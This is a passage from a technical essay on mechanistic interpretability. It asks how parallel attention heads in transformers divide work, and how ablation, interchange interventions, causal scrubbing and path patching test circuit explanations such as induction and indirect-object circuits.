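The score therefore depends on the product of a query that comes directly from the embedding and a key that the previous-token head wrote. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing useful.

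Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words usually follow others don't help. The heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. The attention pattern alone would have been misleading, because it shows the induction head attending to "Dursley" and does not show the earlier head that made the match possible.

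A software bug in the original diagram of composition scores reordered the matrices inside the norm, which leaves eigenvalues unchanged but changes the Frobenius norm. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens and runs in parallel with the previous-token head. If both first-layer heads act only through keys, their contributions to the attention score add, and their effects on attention can interact only through the softmax and normalisation.

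A more elaborate design would give two parallel heads a cross term. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some other two-layer models match more than one token in this way. For example, after the text "x y z … x y", the model should predict z. At the last y, one first-layer head records that the previous token was x. At z, another first-layer head records that the token two places back was x. The induction head multiplies the two heads' outputs together, so removing either head removes the whole cross term.

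### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. Its explanation of how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" involves query, key and value inputs. The table lists the main groups of heads in order.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Act through |
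|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Induction | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | The second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
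| Name movers | The final "to" | "Mary" | The logits |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup heads take over when the name movers are removed.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find what the name movers depend on. They replaced the signal that each earlier head sent to the name movers' queries with its signal from a matching sentence about three unrelated people, then recomputed everything downstream. The heads that stood out were 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). Replacing all four signals together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The weights offer some independent support, since one of the strongest query connections that Yamagiwa and colleagues found runs from 8.10 to name mover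 9.6. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) selectively ablates the query, key and value routes to apply the same distinction to a two-layer model trained on the task.

The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Only 9.6 and 9.9 are parallel, because they are in the same layer. The four S-inhibition heads are common causes of both, so a change in the output of one of them, head 8.10, can change the queries of 9.6 and 9.9 together.

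S-inhibition heads in the same layer, such as 7.3 and 7.9, are also parallel. Both write to the name movers' queries, so there is no cross term between them there, but each has a cross term with whatever the keys at the names contain. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and that the position matters more. A query that contains a position can lower attention to the first "John" only if the key there also contains something about position. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the queries because they thought the keys at "Mary" probably contain little that is specific to the task, so their experiment leaves the keys' contribution to the attention scores largely unexamined.

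The position signal can be traced back a further step, to the induction and duplicate-token heads. Replacing their outputs with ones that carried an altered position produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Altering the name but not the position produced less than 8% of it.

If the circuit suppresses repeated names, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should make the model fail. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a third "John" instead gave a rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" in these texts, which the original circuit doesn't explain.

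### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Attributing a score to pairs of writers is still coarse, because one head can write many kinds of information. In 2025 and 2026, several groups split the stream into features instead. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature n has a fixed direction fₙ and, at position i, a strength zₙ(i). The score is then

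sᵢⱼ = Σₙ Σₚ zₙ(i) zₚ(j) (Qfₙ) · (Kfₚ) + remaining terms.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates each product into two parts. The weights fix (Qfₙ) · (Kfₚ), which is how strongly the two features could interact in that head, and the text determines the features' strengths. The remaining terms come from the autoencoder's constant offset and reconstruction error. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, likewise look for low-dimensional signals that components write and attention heads read.

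*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applied the formula to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the model reads about "Aunt Mary Sue" and later completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two pairs of features explained much of the attention to "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, as in a classic induction head, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the query matched the same feature in the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle feature, contributed little. The two matches therefore add in the attention score, but within each match the query side still multiplies the key side, so the effect of a component that writes one side can depend on the component that writes the other.

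Kamath and colleagues used an intervention to check a simpler version of this prompt, about an "Aunt Sally". When they scaled down the aunt-and-uncle feature in the keys at "Sally" but left the values unchanged, the model began to predict generic aunts' names. This required changing about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the others, which suggests that later heads were compensating.

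A feature pair's contribution to an attention score can be positive or negative, unlike a composition score, which has no sign. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku relies on one set of heads that responds to agreement and another that responds to conflict. Pairing "yellow" in the query with "banana" in the key raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, while "red" in the query had the opposite effect. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

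The method explains scores better than it explains attention. Kamath and colleagues note that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others, and they had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

Rotary position embeddings are a further complication. Many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, which inserts a rotation matrix R between Q and K:

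sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ Qᵀ R K xⱼ.

R depends only on the distance between i and j. The score is still a sum over pairs of features, but the same pair can raise the score at a short distance and lower it at a long one.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) includes this rotation and splits the weights rather than the stream. It decomposes the query and key matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into parts that each read the stream along a single direction. All the heads in a layer share these directions, so the number that a query part reads from the stream is a common parent of several parallel heads' queries.

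One pair of parts, a query part and a key part, produced much of the attention to recent tokens in the layer's main previous-token head and several neighbouring heads. Both parts were in use on more than 96% of tokens. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, whereas ablating other query parts had no distinguishable effect. The heads seemed to copy from largely different parts of the stream, so their attention to a position had a common cause even though they took different content from it.

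The same query part also interacted with a second key part, which responded to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and directed attention to them at longer distances. Because the attention score is a sum of products of query and key parts, removing the query part would delete both products, while removing either key part would delete only one.

A table of feature pairs can also contain cross terms that serve no evident purpose. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studies single attention heads trained to find the position whose two hidden variables match those in the query. Each variable had several independent coordinates. When the head had at least as many dimensions as the two variables had coordinates in total, each query coordinate interacted mainly with its counterpart in the key. With fewer dimensions, the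 head compressed the variables, and unrelated coordinates also interacted. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this tolerable, because the correct position only has to score higher than the rest.

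## Whether parallel components are separate functional units

The causal graph shows that heads in the same layer don't affect one another. Researchers often want to claim that the heads also have separate functions, for example that one tracks whether a noun is masculine or feminine and another tracks whether it is singular or plural. The graph alone can't support this, because two heads can each compute half of the same answer without affecting each other.

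### Causal abstraction and interchange tests

Causal abstraction is a way to test claims about function. A researcher writes a small causal model with meaningful variables, matches each variable to a group of variables in the network, and checks whether interventions have corresponding effects in both. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to language models in 2021. The researcher runs the network on one text (the base) but sets one group of its variables to the values they take on another text (the source). This is the same operation as resampling ablation, but here the small model predicts what the output should become.

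The French word for "small" can be "petit", "petite", "petits" or "petites", depending on the noun. In the small model, the text determines two variables, gender and number, which together determine the ending. These variables have a common parent and no arrow between them, so it is natural to match gender to one head, A, and number to a parallel head, B. The base text could be about some tables (feminine plural, "petites") and the source text about a book (masculine singular, "petit"). Replacing A's output on the base text with its output on the source text should then give "petits", and doing the same for B should give "petite".

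Let g be 1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, and let n be 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Suppose that later layers read gender from one coordinate of the residual stream and number from another, and that only A and B write to these coordinates. The last two columns show what the later layers read after a swap.

| Design | A writes | B writes | After swapping A | After swapping the gender coordinate of both |
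|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor each | (g, 0) | (0, n) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Both factors shared | (g/2, n/2) | (g/2, n/2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| A does everything | (g, n) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

All three designs give the right adjective on every text. The heads are parallel in all of them, so swapping A's output never changes B's. But swapping A's output gives "petits" in the first design, leaves the ending undetermined in the second, and gives "petit" in the third. Swapping the gender coordinate of both heads together gives "petits" in all three. The two-variable account is therefore correct for every design, but each variable corresponds to a single head only in the first.

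To claim that two high-level variables share a parent, a researcher needs two separate groups of network variables, and swapping either group must change the output as predicted. The choice of source texts also matters. If every source differs from its base only in gender, swapping A in the third design changes only the gender, and A looks like a pure gender head. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Position* that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't. They also describe the result of ablating a circuit as an intervention effect, "not yet a unique localisation".

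Weaker tests can give the wrong answer. *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer* (Quirke, 2026) studied heads that met three common criteria: the behaviour depended on them, their activity encoded the relevant quantity linearly, and restoring their output after ablation restored the behaviour. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five families of computation, these heads routinely failed to carry the computation into a different prompt. Restoration puts back the same output on the same prompt, so it can't show whether that output would have the same effect in a different prompt.

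A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason if it covers only part of a component's output. Suppose a component writes (d, 0), where d varies between texts, but later layers read only the second coordinate, so the component has no effect on behaviour. If d is 0 on the base and 2 on the source, swapping only the part of the output along the diagonal (1, 1) changes the base output from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Later layers then read a 1 that the component never writes by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes such an illusion in the indirect-object task, where patching a direction in an MLP layer's activity wrote to a stream direction that the layer does not normally write to on this task. The remedy was to measure how much each component wrote along that stream direction on ordinary prompts, which showed that only the S-inhibition heads' contributions changed with the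 order of the names.

### From independent factors to one head per factor

There is a tempting argument that would make these tests unnecessary:

1. The task has factors that vary independently.
2. The residual stream stores the factors in orthogonal subspaces.
3. The heads in a layer compute independently of one another.
4. Therefore, each head serves one factor.

Data can be constructed to make the first premise true, and small models trained on such data provide good evidence for the second. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five random processes into one sequence. At each step, every process emitted one symbol from its set of three or four, and a single token represented the combination, giving 432 possible tokens. The transformer received only the token numbers, with no indication that each one encoded five symbols.

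To predict the next token, a model has to track what past tokens imply about each process's hidden state. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, whereas tracking the five processes separately takes only 10, two for each. In a four-layer model with a 120-dimensional residual stream, 11 dimensions came to hold 95% of the variance, while a joint representation would have needed 135. The five processes' subspaces were only approximately orthogonal. Their dimensions added up to 14, but together they spanned 12.

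Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This made beliefs about the factors depend on one another, so tracking each factor separately lost information. The models still compressed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With enough noise, they later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. Training therefore seems to favour separate storage rather than merely allow it.

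The third premise is true of how the components are connected, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the premises restricts which subspaces a head can write to. The second and third designs in the table satisfy all three premises, yet the conclusion is false for them. A head has only one attention pattern, but its value and output matrices can copy information within several orthogonal subspaces at once without mixing them.

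### Transformers trained on factored processes

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests whether parallel attention heads are separate functional units, using transformers trained on factored sequence processes, for which theory specifies the update each factor needs. The factors occupy orthogonal subspaces and their updates are independent, conditions that strongly favour separate heads. Even so, the attention circuits that carry out the updates need not be separate.

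The reason lies in the sum over heads. If P projects the stream onto one factor's subspace, the attention layer changes that factor's representation at position i by

Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ P Wₕ xⱼ,

where Wₕ is again the product of head h's output and value matrices. An accurate prediction constrains this total for each factor, but not the separate terms. If one head contributes more and another contributes correspondingly less, the total stays the same.

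Across the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to implement a single factor, and some contributed to several factors at once. Which pattern emerged depended on the number of heads, the training dynamics and the spectrum of the process that generated the data.

The spectrum determines which attention patterns the factors need. In simple cases, each step multiplies the influence of a past token by a fixed number λ, an eigenvalue of the process. A token k places back then needs a weight proportional to λᵏ. Two factors with the same positive λ need the same pattern, so one head can serve both. Factors with λ = 0.7 and λ = 0.3 need different patterns, which one head can't supply exactly.

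A negative λ needs weights that alternate in sign, but a softmax never produces a negative weight. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined single processes with a negative λ. Models with one head learned an incomplete representation and predicted worse. With a second head, they reached the solution the theory predicts. The two heads jointly performed a single function, with their attention patterns acting as the positive and negative parts of one update.

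With two factors, the same pair of heads could serve both. Suppose one factor has λ = 0.7 and the other has λ = −0.7. One head attends only to tokens an even number of places back, and the other only to tokens an odd number back. Leaving aside the requirement that each head's weights sum to one, the arithmetic is:

| Places back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even head | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
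| Odd head | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.343 |
| First factor: even plus odd | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 |
| Second factor: even minus odd | 1 | −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.343 |

Neither head's attention pattern matches what either factor needs. A researcher who examined each head separately might describe the heads as tracking even and odd positions, a distinction that is irrelevant to the task.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces effective subspace attention, a measure for such cases. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their value and output matrices do in one factor's subspace into a single number. In the simplest case, each head multiplies what it copies within the subspace by a constant cₕ, and the combined weight from position i to position j would be Σₕ cₕ Aʰᵢⱼ. In the example above, the constants are 1 and 1 for the first factor and 1 and −1 for the second, which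 gives the last two rows of the table. The heads together can thus implement a precise, predicted computation even when they look uninterpretable individually.

This shows that independent factors don't have to be handled by separate heads, but not how often natural language models share circuits in this way. In those models, the true factors are unknown, so a head that looks uninterpretable could be part of a shared circuit, or the researcher could have chosen the wrong factors.

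### Parameters that span several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues looked for units in a language model's weights without assuming that these were heads. In the second of the model's four attention layers, they found 15 active query parts and 48 active key parts. Most of these parts had some weight in every head, and none was confined to a single head.

Bushnaq and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that the computations span several heads. By default, a part in their method covers a layer's whole query or key matrix, including every head's rows. A part would be confined to one head only if its weights in all the other heads were zero, and small nonzero weights there might have no effect. The ablation described earlier is stronger evidence, because removing a single query part reduced attention to recent tokens in many heads at once.

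Even then, the heads were not interchangeable. Several shared the part that directs attention to punctuation and line breaks, but it worked over different distances in each. One head seemed to attend to such tokens many positions back, while two others reached back only a few. The main previous-token head had more than one function, since it placed only about 60% of its attention on the previous token and also took part in the attention to punctuation.

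Some researchers use "attention-head superposition" for any computation spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues use the term only when a layer implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. A layer that spreads just one computation across three heads would not meet their definition.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* examines a one-layer model with two heads that solves its task perfectly. The correct output depends on a combination of earlier tokens, so what a head should copy from one token depends on others it isn't attending to. The heads use nested conditions, each attending to one token if it is present and otherwise to another, and the two heads' outputs interfere to give the right answer. The post also discusses an earlier example in which the heads' roles were easier to separate, because one head wrote a prediction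 and the other cancelled it when a required token was missing.

### How training coordinates parallel components

The heads in these models divide a task even though no head receives another's output during a forward pass. Training coordinates them by adjusting all the heads to reduce the same error.

Suppose two heads contribute w₁z and w₂z, and the target is z. The squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)²z², so both weights have the same gradient, which depends on their sum. If w₁ starts at 0.6 and w₂ at 0, gradient descent raises both by equal amounts until they reach 0.8 and 0.2. Swapping the starting values swaps the final values. Both weights stop changing once their sum reaches 1, however unequal they are.

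In a causal graph of training, each head's weights after an update depend on all the heads' weights before the update. This graph therefore has paths between parallel heads, which the graph of a forward pass lacks. Once the trained weights are frozen, the heads no longer influence each other's weights, but the division of labour produced by that influence remains, and one head's weights can be understood only by considering the other's.

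Training doesn't always divide work cleanly among attention heads. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), an attention layer learns to recover a token that carries a signal from a sequence of noise tokens, and combines its heads' outputs with equal weight. Redundant or poorly specialised heads can add persistent noise to the result. Value matrices can reduce this noise but not remove it, because they act the same way on every input. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) uses a similar retrieval task to study how much training data a model needs before distinct specialised heads emerge, so the division of labour depends partly on the size of the dataset.

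A function can also move between heads during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that different heads could fill a role at different times while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes also tended to have similar algorithms and types of component.

### The case for specialised heads

Many heads, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and the name movers of the indirect-object circuit, have recognisable roles. There is also reason to expect specialisation, because functions that need different attention patterns compete when they share a head. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that spreading a fixed number of key dimensions over several heads reduces interference between the relations that a layer must recognise. But a head with too few dimensions can't represent its relation.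 On this account, a model can have both specialised heads and spare ones that a researcher can remove safely.

Adler and colleagues ranked heads without starting from a list of expected roles, using how far each head's output departed from a prediction based on average attention. Heads that earlier research had linked to learning from the prompt clustered at the top. For tasks defined by examples in the prompt, they could also make a model perform the task by injecting these departures from selected heads. This worked about as well as selecting heads by a standard causal method. Making a model perform a task this way is better evidence of function than a distinctive attention pattern, but injecting several heads' outputs together doesn't show what each head does alone.

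Two studies of Mistral-7B seem to disagree about how specialised its heads are. *Head Pursuit* (2025) collected each head's outputs over many trivia questions and looked for the few vocabulary directions that best accounted for them. It gives examples of heads with a clear specialisation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified where all 1,024 heads attended, using 102,400 queries from ordinary windows of text. It excluded attention to "sinks", which are tokens that absorb a head's surplus attention. For the median head, the most common kind of operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention.

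These findings are compatible because a head can attend for many reasons and still write about a narrow subject, and a list of clear examples doesn't show what the typical head is like. Trivia questions also use only part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting attention heads that follows earlier displays of neurons and features across the full range of data. Looking across that range makes it easier to tell whether a head has one role overall or only on the chosen prompts.

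Labels based on task performance are less specific. *Causal Head Gating* learns a gate for every head in Llama 3 models, then classes each head as facilitating a task, interfering with it or irrelevant to it. Both heads in the even-and-odd example would count as facilitating, even though neither has a factor of its own.

### When to group heads and when to separate them

There is good reason to treat two parallel heads as separate units if swapping either one changes only its own factor, across source texts that vary several factors. The case is stronger if this also holds on varied text and the two functions need attention patterns that one head couldn't supply. Distinct attention patterns alone aren't enough, as the even and odd heads show.

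Grouping the heads is better if swapping them individually gives mixed or partial results but swapping a shared subspace across the heads gives the predicted result. The same is true of neurons. In the "greater than" experiment with GPT-2 small, no single neuron could make the comparison, so a high-level variable for the comparison would have to correspond to a group of neurons.

Similar weights can also suggest that components form a group. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) shuffled the query-key matrices among induction heads and the value-output matrices among previous-token heads, and the models' predictions got only slightly worse. The two kinds of head also shared a small subspace that held nearly all the information needed for copying. Removing this subspace from the attention calculation had a large effect on accuracy, and keeping only this subspace had a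 large effect in the opposite direction. The shuffling suggests that heads of the same kind do similar work, but it doesn't show whether each head does the whole job or the heads do it together.

An analysis that starts with individual heads can miss a function spread over many of them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) starts with the residual stream, using interventions to find the subspaces that carry the relevant information. It then projects each head's query or value weights onto those subspaces and measures the size of the result to estimate how strongly the head reads from them. This method can reveal whether one head or many read the same subspace.

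## Ablating parallel components separately or together

Swapping outputs between texts can show which variable a component carries. Ablation is a simpler test of whether the model depends on a component's output at all, but it also requires a replacement for that output. A researcher who ablates several parallel components can take all the replacements from one text or each from a different text. The components don't influence one another, but the choice still affects the result because their outputs normally vary together and later components use them together.

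### Combinations that never occur in an ordinary run

In the running example, a = s + t and b = s − t each have variance 5, and their covariance is 3. If a researcher takes a from one randomly chosen text and b from another, each output keeps its variance, but the covariance falls to 0. The table shows how this affects a later component that reads the sum or the difference.

| Replacement | Variance of a + b | Variance of a − b |
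|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| a and b from one other text | 16 | 4 |
| a and b from two different texts | 10 | 10 |
| a from another text, b unchanged | 10 | 10 |
| a set to its mean, b unchanged | 5 | 5 |
| a and b both set to their means | 0 | 0 |

Resampling a alone has the same effect on these variances as resampling a and b separately. So ablating even one component breaks its usual relationship with the components parallel to it.

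On the four texts of the example, a + b is always 4 or −4. Sampling a and b separately produces 16 equally likely pairs, 12 of which occur on none of the texts. One of these is a = 3 and b = 3, which sums to 6. A later neuron with activity max(0, a + b − 4) is inactive on all four texts, but this pair raises its activity to 2. Training did not optimize the neuron's response to that pair, so the resulting change in the model's output may reveal little about what a or b normally does.

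Resampling a and b jointly isn't always less disruptive than resampling them separately. Joint resampling preserves the relationship between a and b but breaks their relationships with everything the researcher leaves in place, including s, which the residual stream carries past both components. For example, a later neuron that reads a + b − 2s has an input of 0 on every text before resampling. Taking a and b from one other text raises the variance of that input to 32, while taking them from two different texts raises it only to 26.

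### One replacement text or several

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues faced this choice in *Causal scrubbing* (2022), which describes a method for testing explanations of a model. The researcher states which feature of the text each part of the model conveys. If a head conveys only whether the text has some property, then replacing its output with its output on any other text that matches the original on that property should work equally well. The method makes all the swaps the explanation permits, then measures how well the model performs. Parts that the explanation treats as unimportant can take their activations from any text.

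The method's developers discuss a case with four unimportant activations, where R and S feed an important node V, and X and Y feed another important node Z. The replacement activations could all come from one text, from a separate text for each pair, or from a separate text for each activation. The developers consider all three experiments reasonable, but say that they test different hypotheses. Sampling more activations separately allows more swaps, so it tests a more specific claim.

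Suppose the model's loss includes the square of a − b, which averages 4 on ordinary texts. Replacing both a and b with their values from a single other text leaves the average at 4, which supports the claim that the task doesn't need any information the pair carries about the particular text. Taking the two values from different texts raises the average to 10, which refutes the stronger claim that the relationship between a and b doesn't matter either.

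By default, causal scrubbing uses one text for all the unimportant inputs to a given node and different texts for different nodes. Sampling every unimportant activation separately would make the result depend on how the researcher draws the graph. For example, a researcher could split an activation a, with variance 5, into a/2 + a/2. The split doesn't change the computation, but sampling the two halves separately reduces the variance of their sum to 2.5. Using one text is also meant to give each important node reasonably normal inputs, with some of their usual correlations, though the developers aren't sure which correlations matter.

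In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, one developer describes the method as a way to test how good the model would be if it relied only on the input correlations named in the explanation. In the same comment, the developer regrets having been too confident about how to interpret the method's numbers.

### The parenthesis classifier

The developers tried the method on a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and no suffix has more opening than closing parentheses. According to their explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the counts and head 2.1 checks the suffixes. Heads 2.0 and 2.1 are parallel, and the scrub gives each its own replacement string, which has to agree with the original only on the result of that head's test.

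On random strings, the intact model had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raised it to 4.30. The last column shows where each result falls between these two values.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check counts, head 2.1 checks suffixes | 0.52 | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
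| As above, with head 2.1's input at each position from a separate string | 0.97 | 77% |
| As above, with the second attention layer's part of that input drawn at random | 0.81 | 81% |
| Combined explanation of all three heads and their inputs | 1.22 | 72% |

Even the best of these explanations doesn't fully separate the parallel heads. For about half of the strings that fail only the suffix test, head 2.0's output was evidence that the string was unbalanced, although the explanation assigns that test to head 2.1.

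The fourth row is surprising because the loss improves even though the scrub discards information. At each position, head 2.1 reads a sum of several components' outputs. The third row takes the whole sum at a position from one string, which preserves the correlations between its terms, while the fourth takes one term from an unrelated string. The developers concluded that correlations between the sampled inputs had hurt performance. A plausible reason is that head 2.1 signals "unbalanced" if any position looks wrong. If the terms normally vary in the same direction, sampling them separately makes their sum less variable, as it did for a + b, and produces fewer false alarms. The developers considered the improvement unjustified and took it as a reason to search deliberately for permitted swaps that make an explanation fail.

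The percentages also make the combined explanation seem better than its loss implies. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. The scrubbed model was still right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but it was far too confident when it was wrong.

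### Copying shared nodes for path patching

Path patching is similar to causal scrubbing but simpler, and it uses only two texts, a reference and a counterfactual. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find each node whose output goes to more than one later node, then copy it and everything that feeds it so that each later node has its own version. Repeating this back to the input gives every path its own copy of the text. The order of copying doesn't affect the result.

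Copying the model so that each path has its own residual stream removes the common cause of parallel heads. Two heads on different paths then vary together only if the researcher gives those paths related texts. The researcher gives the important paths the reference text and all the unimportant paths the same counterfactual text. If the two texts are drawn independently, correlations remain within each group of paths but not between the groups.

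Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give several reasons for using a single counterfactual text. Suppose three parallel components compute the same function, whose value is 1 or −1 equally often, and a later node averages their outputs. With one counterfactual text, the average is still 1 or −1. With three independent texts, it is 1/3 or −1/3 three quarters of the time, values the node never takes in an ordinary run. A single text also solves the problem of the two halves of a, because they keep their normal sum. It lets a researcher leave out two paths that cancel on the dataset. It also reduces computation, since the software can store an intermediate result and reuse it for many of the paths, whose number grows exponentially.

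A hypothesis can pass this test while omitting components that contribute. Suppose five parallel components give the same answer whenever they receive the same text, and the majority answer determines the output. If three of them receive the reference text, the other two cannot change the output. Any three components would pass, so the test shows that a set is sufficient to preserve the behaviour, but not that it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect a similar result when correlated heuristics feed a function that saturates.

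A study of induction heads shows how much a researcher can miss by treating the heads parallel to an important one as unimportant. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each. The initial hypothesis was that the induction heads' keys depended on only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, and that their queries and values depended on none. It explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads, from the current token and a few recent ones, raised this to 55.2%. Adding paths for a separate tendency to repeat earlier tokens raised it to 73.5%.

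The counterfactual text also determines what an ablation removes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N was a number, and the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 6.1 lowered this rate to 83.9%, while giving the head a different number left it almost unchanged at 88.3%. These results are consistent with their speculation that the head helps to recognise that N is a number but doesn't convey which number it is.

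### Parallel components cannot compensate

Ablating a component can change the outputs of later components but not of parallel ones, whatever replacement the researcher uses, because only the later components read a stream that contains the replacement.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a component P that adds x to the correct token's logit and a later component N that adds −0.7x. If N reads P's output and partly erases it, ablating P can also remove N's contribution, in which case the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda don't count it as erasure if an earlier component causes both contributions and P has no influence on N. In that case, N still adds −0.7x after the ablation, so the logit falls by the full x. Both arrangements produce the same negative correlation in recorded activity, and only ablating P distinguishes them.

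Wang and colleagues first noticed this kind of compensation in 2022, in the backup heads of the indirect-object circuit. When they ablated the name movers, the negative name movers also had a weaker effect, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts.

Rushing and Nanda describe the name movers as in earlier layers than their backups. This is mostly true, but two of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues list, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and four more are in the same layer as name mover 10.0. Heads in the same layer don't read each other's outputs, so a backup can respond only to the ablation of name movers in earlier layers.

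| Name mover ablated | Backups whose output can change | Backups whose output cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 or 9.9 | 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 9.0, 9.7 |
| 10.0 | 11.2, 11.9 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 add the same vectors to the stream whether or not the name movers are present. Their direct contributions to the logits can change only because the ablation changes the scale of the final normalisation. If that scale falls by 5%, their contributions rise by about 5.3%, and so does the contribution of every other component whose output the ablation can't change, including the embedding. A researcher can check this by holding the scale at its original value, which should make the apparent response of a same-layer backup disappear. The two heads may still help produce the correct name, but not in response to the ablation.

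### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a larger model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on another prompt, using 15 alternative prompts, and measured how much each of the other layers then contributed to the model's preferred answer. All the heads in the ablated layer took their outputs from the same alternative prompt, so these parallel components were resampled together.

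After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more. For example, layer 20 partly made up for the loss of layer 18. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs often lowered the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, but they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted this answer was ablated.

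Erasure and self-repair can both make an ablation appear harmless, as a small model shows. Let x normally equal u, and let the output be y = x + f. Under erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 with or without x. Under self-repair, f is 0 when x is u and u when x is replaced by 0, so y is always u. Ablating x has no total effect in either case, although x is useful to the output only under self-repair.

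In the real model, the compensation was partial. At middle layers, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable after ablations of layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in later layers' changes. Almost all of that response came from the late MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues held the final normalisation scale fixed, so layers that weren't downstream of the ablation kept exactly the same measured contributions. They counted the MLP in the ablated layer as downstream. In their equations, that MLP reads the stream from before attention, as in a parallel block, but they explain that MLPs follow attention in this model.

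Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it might still encourage it. McGrath and colleagues speculated, without direct evidence, that gradient descent sometimes damages components during training and thereby favors models that can do without them.

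### Self-repair from the final normalisation

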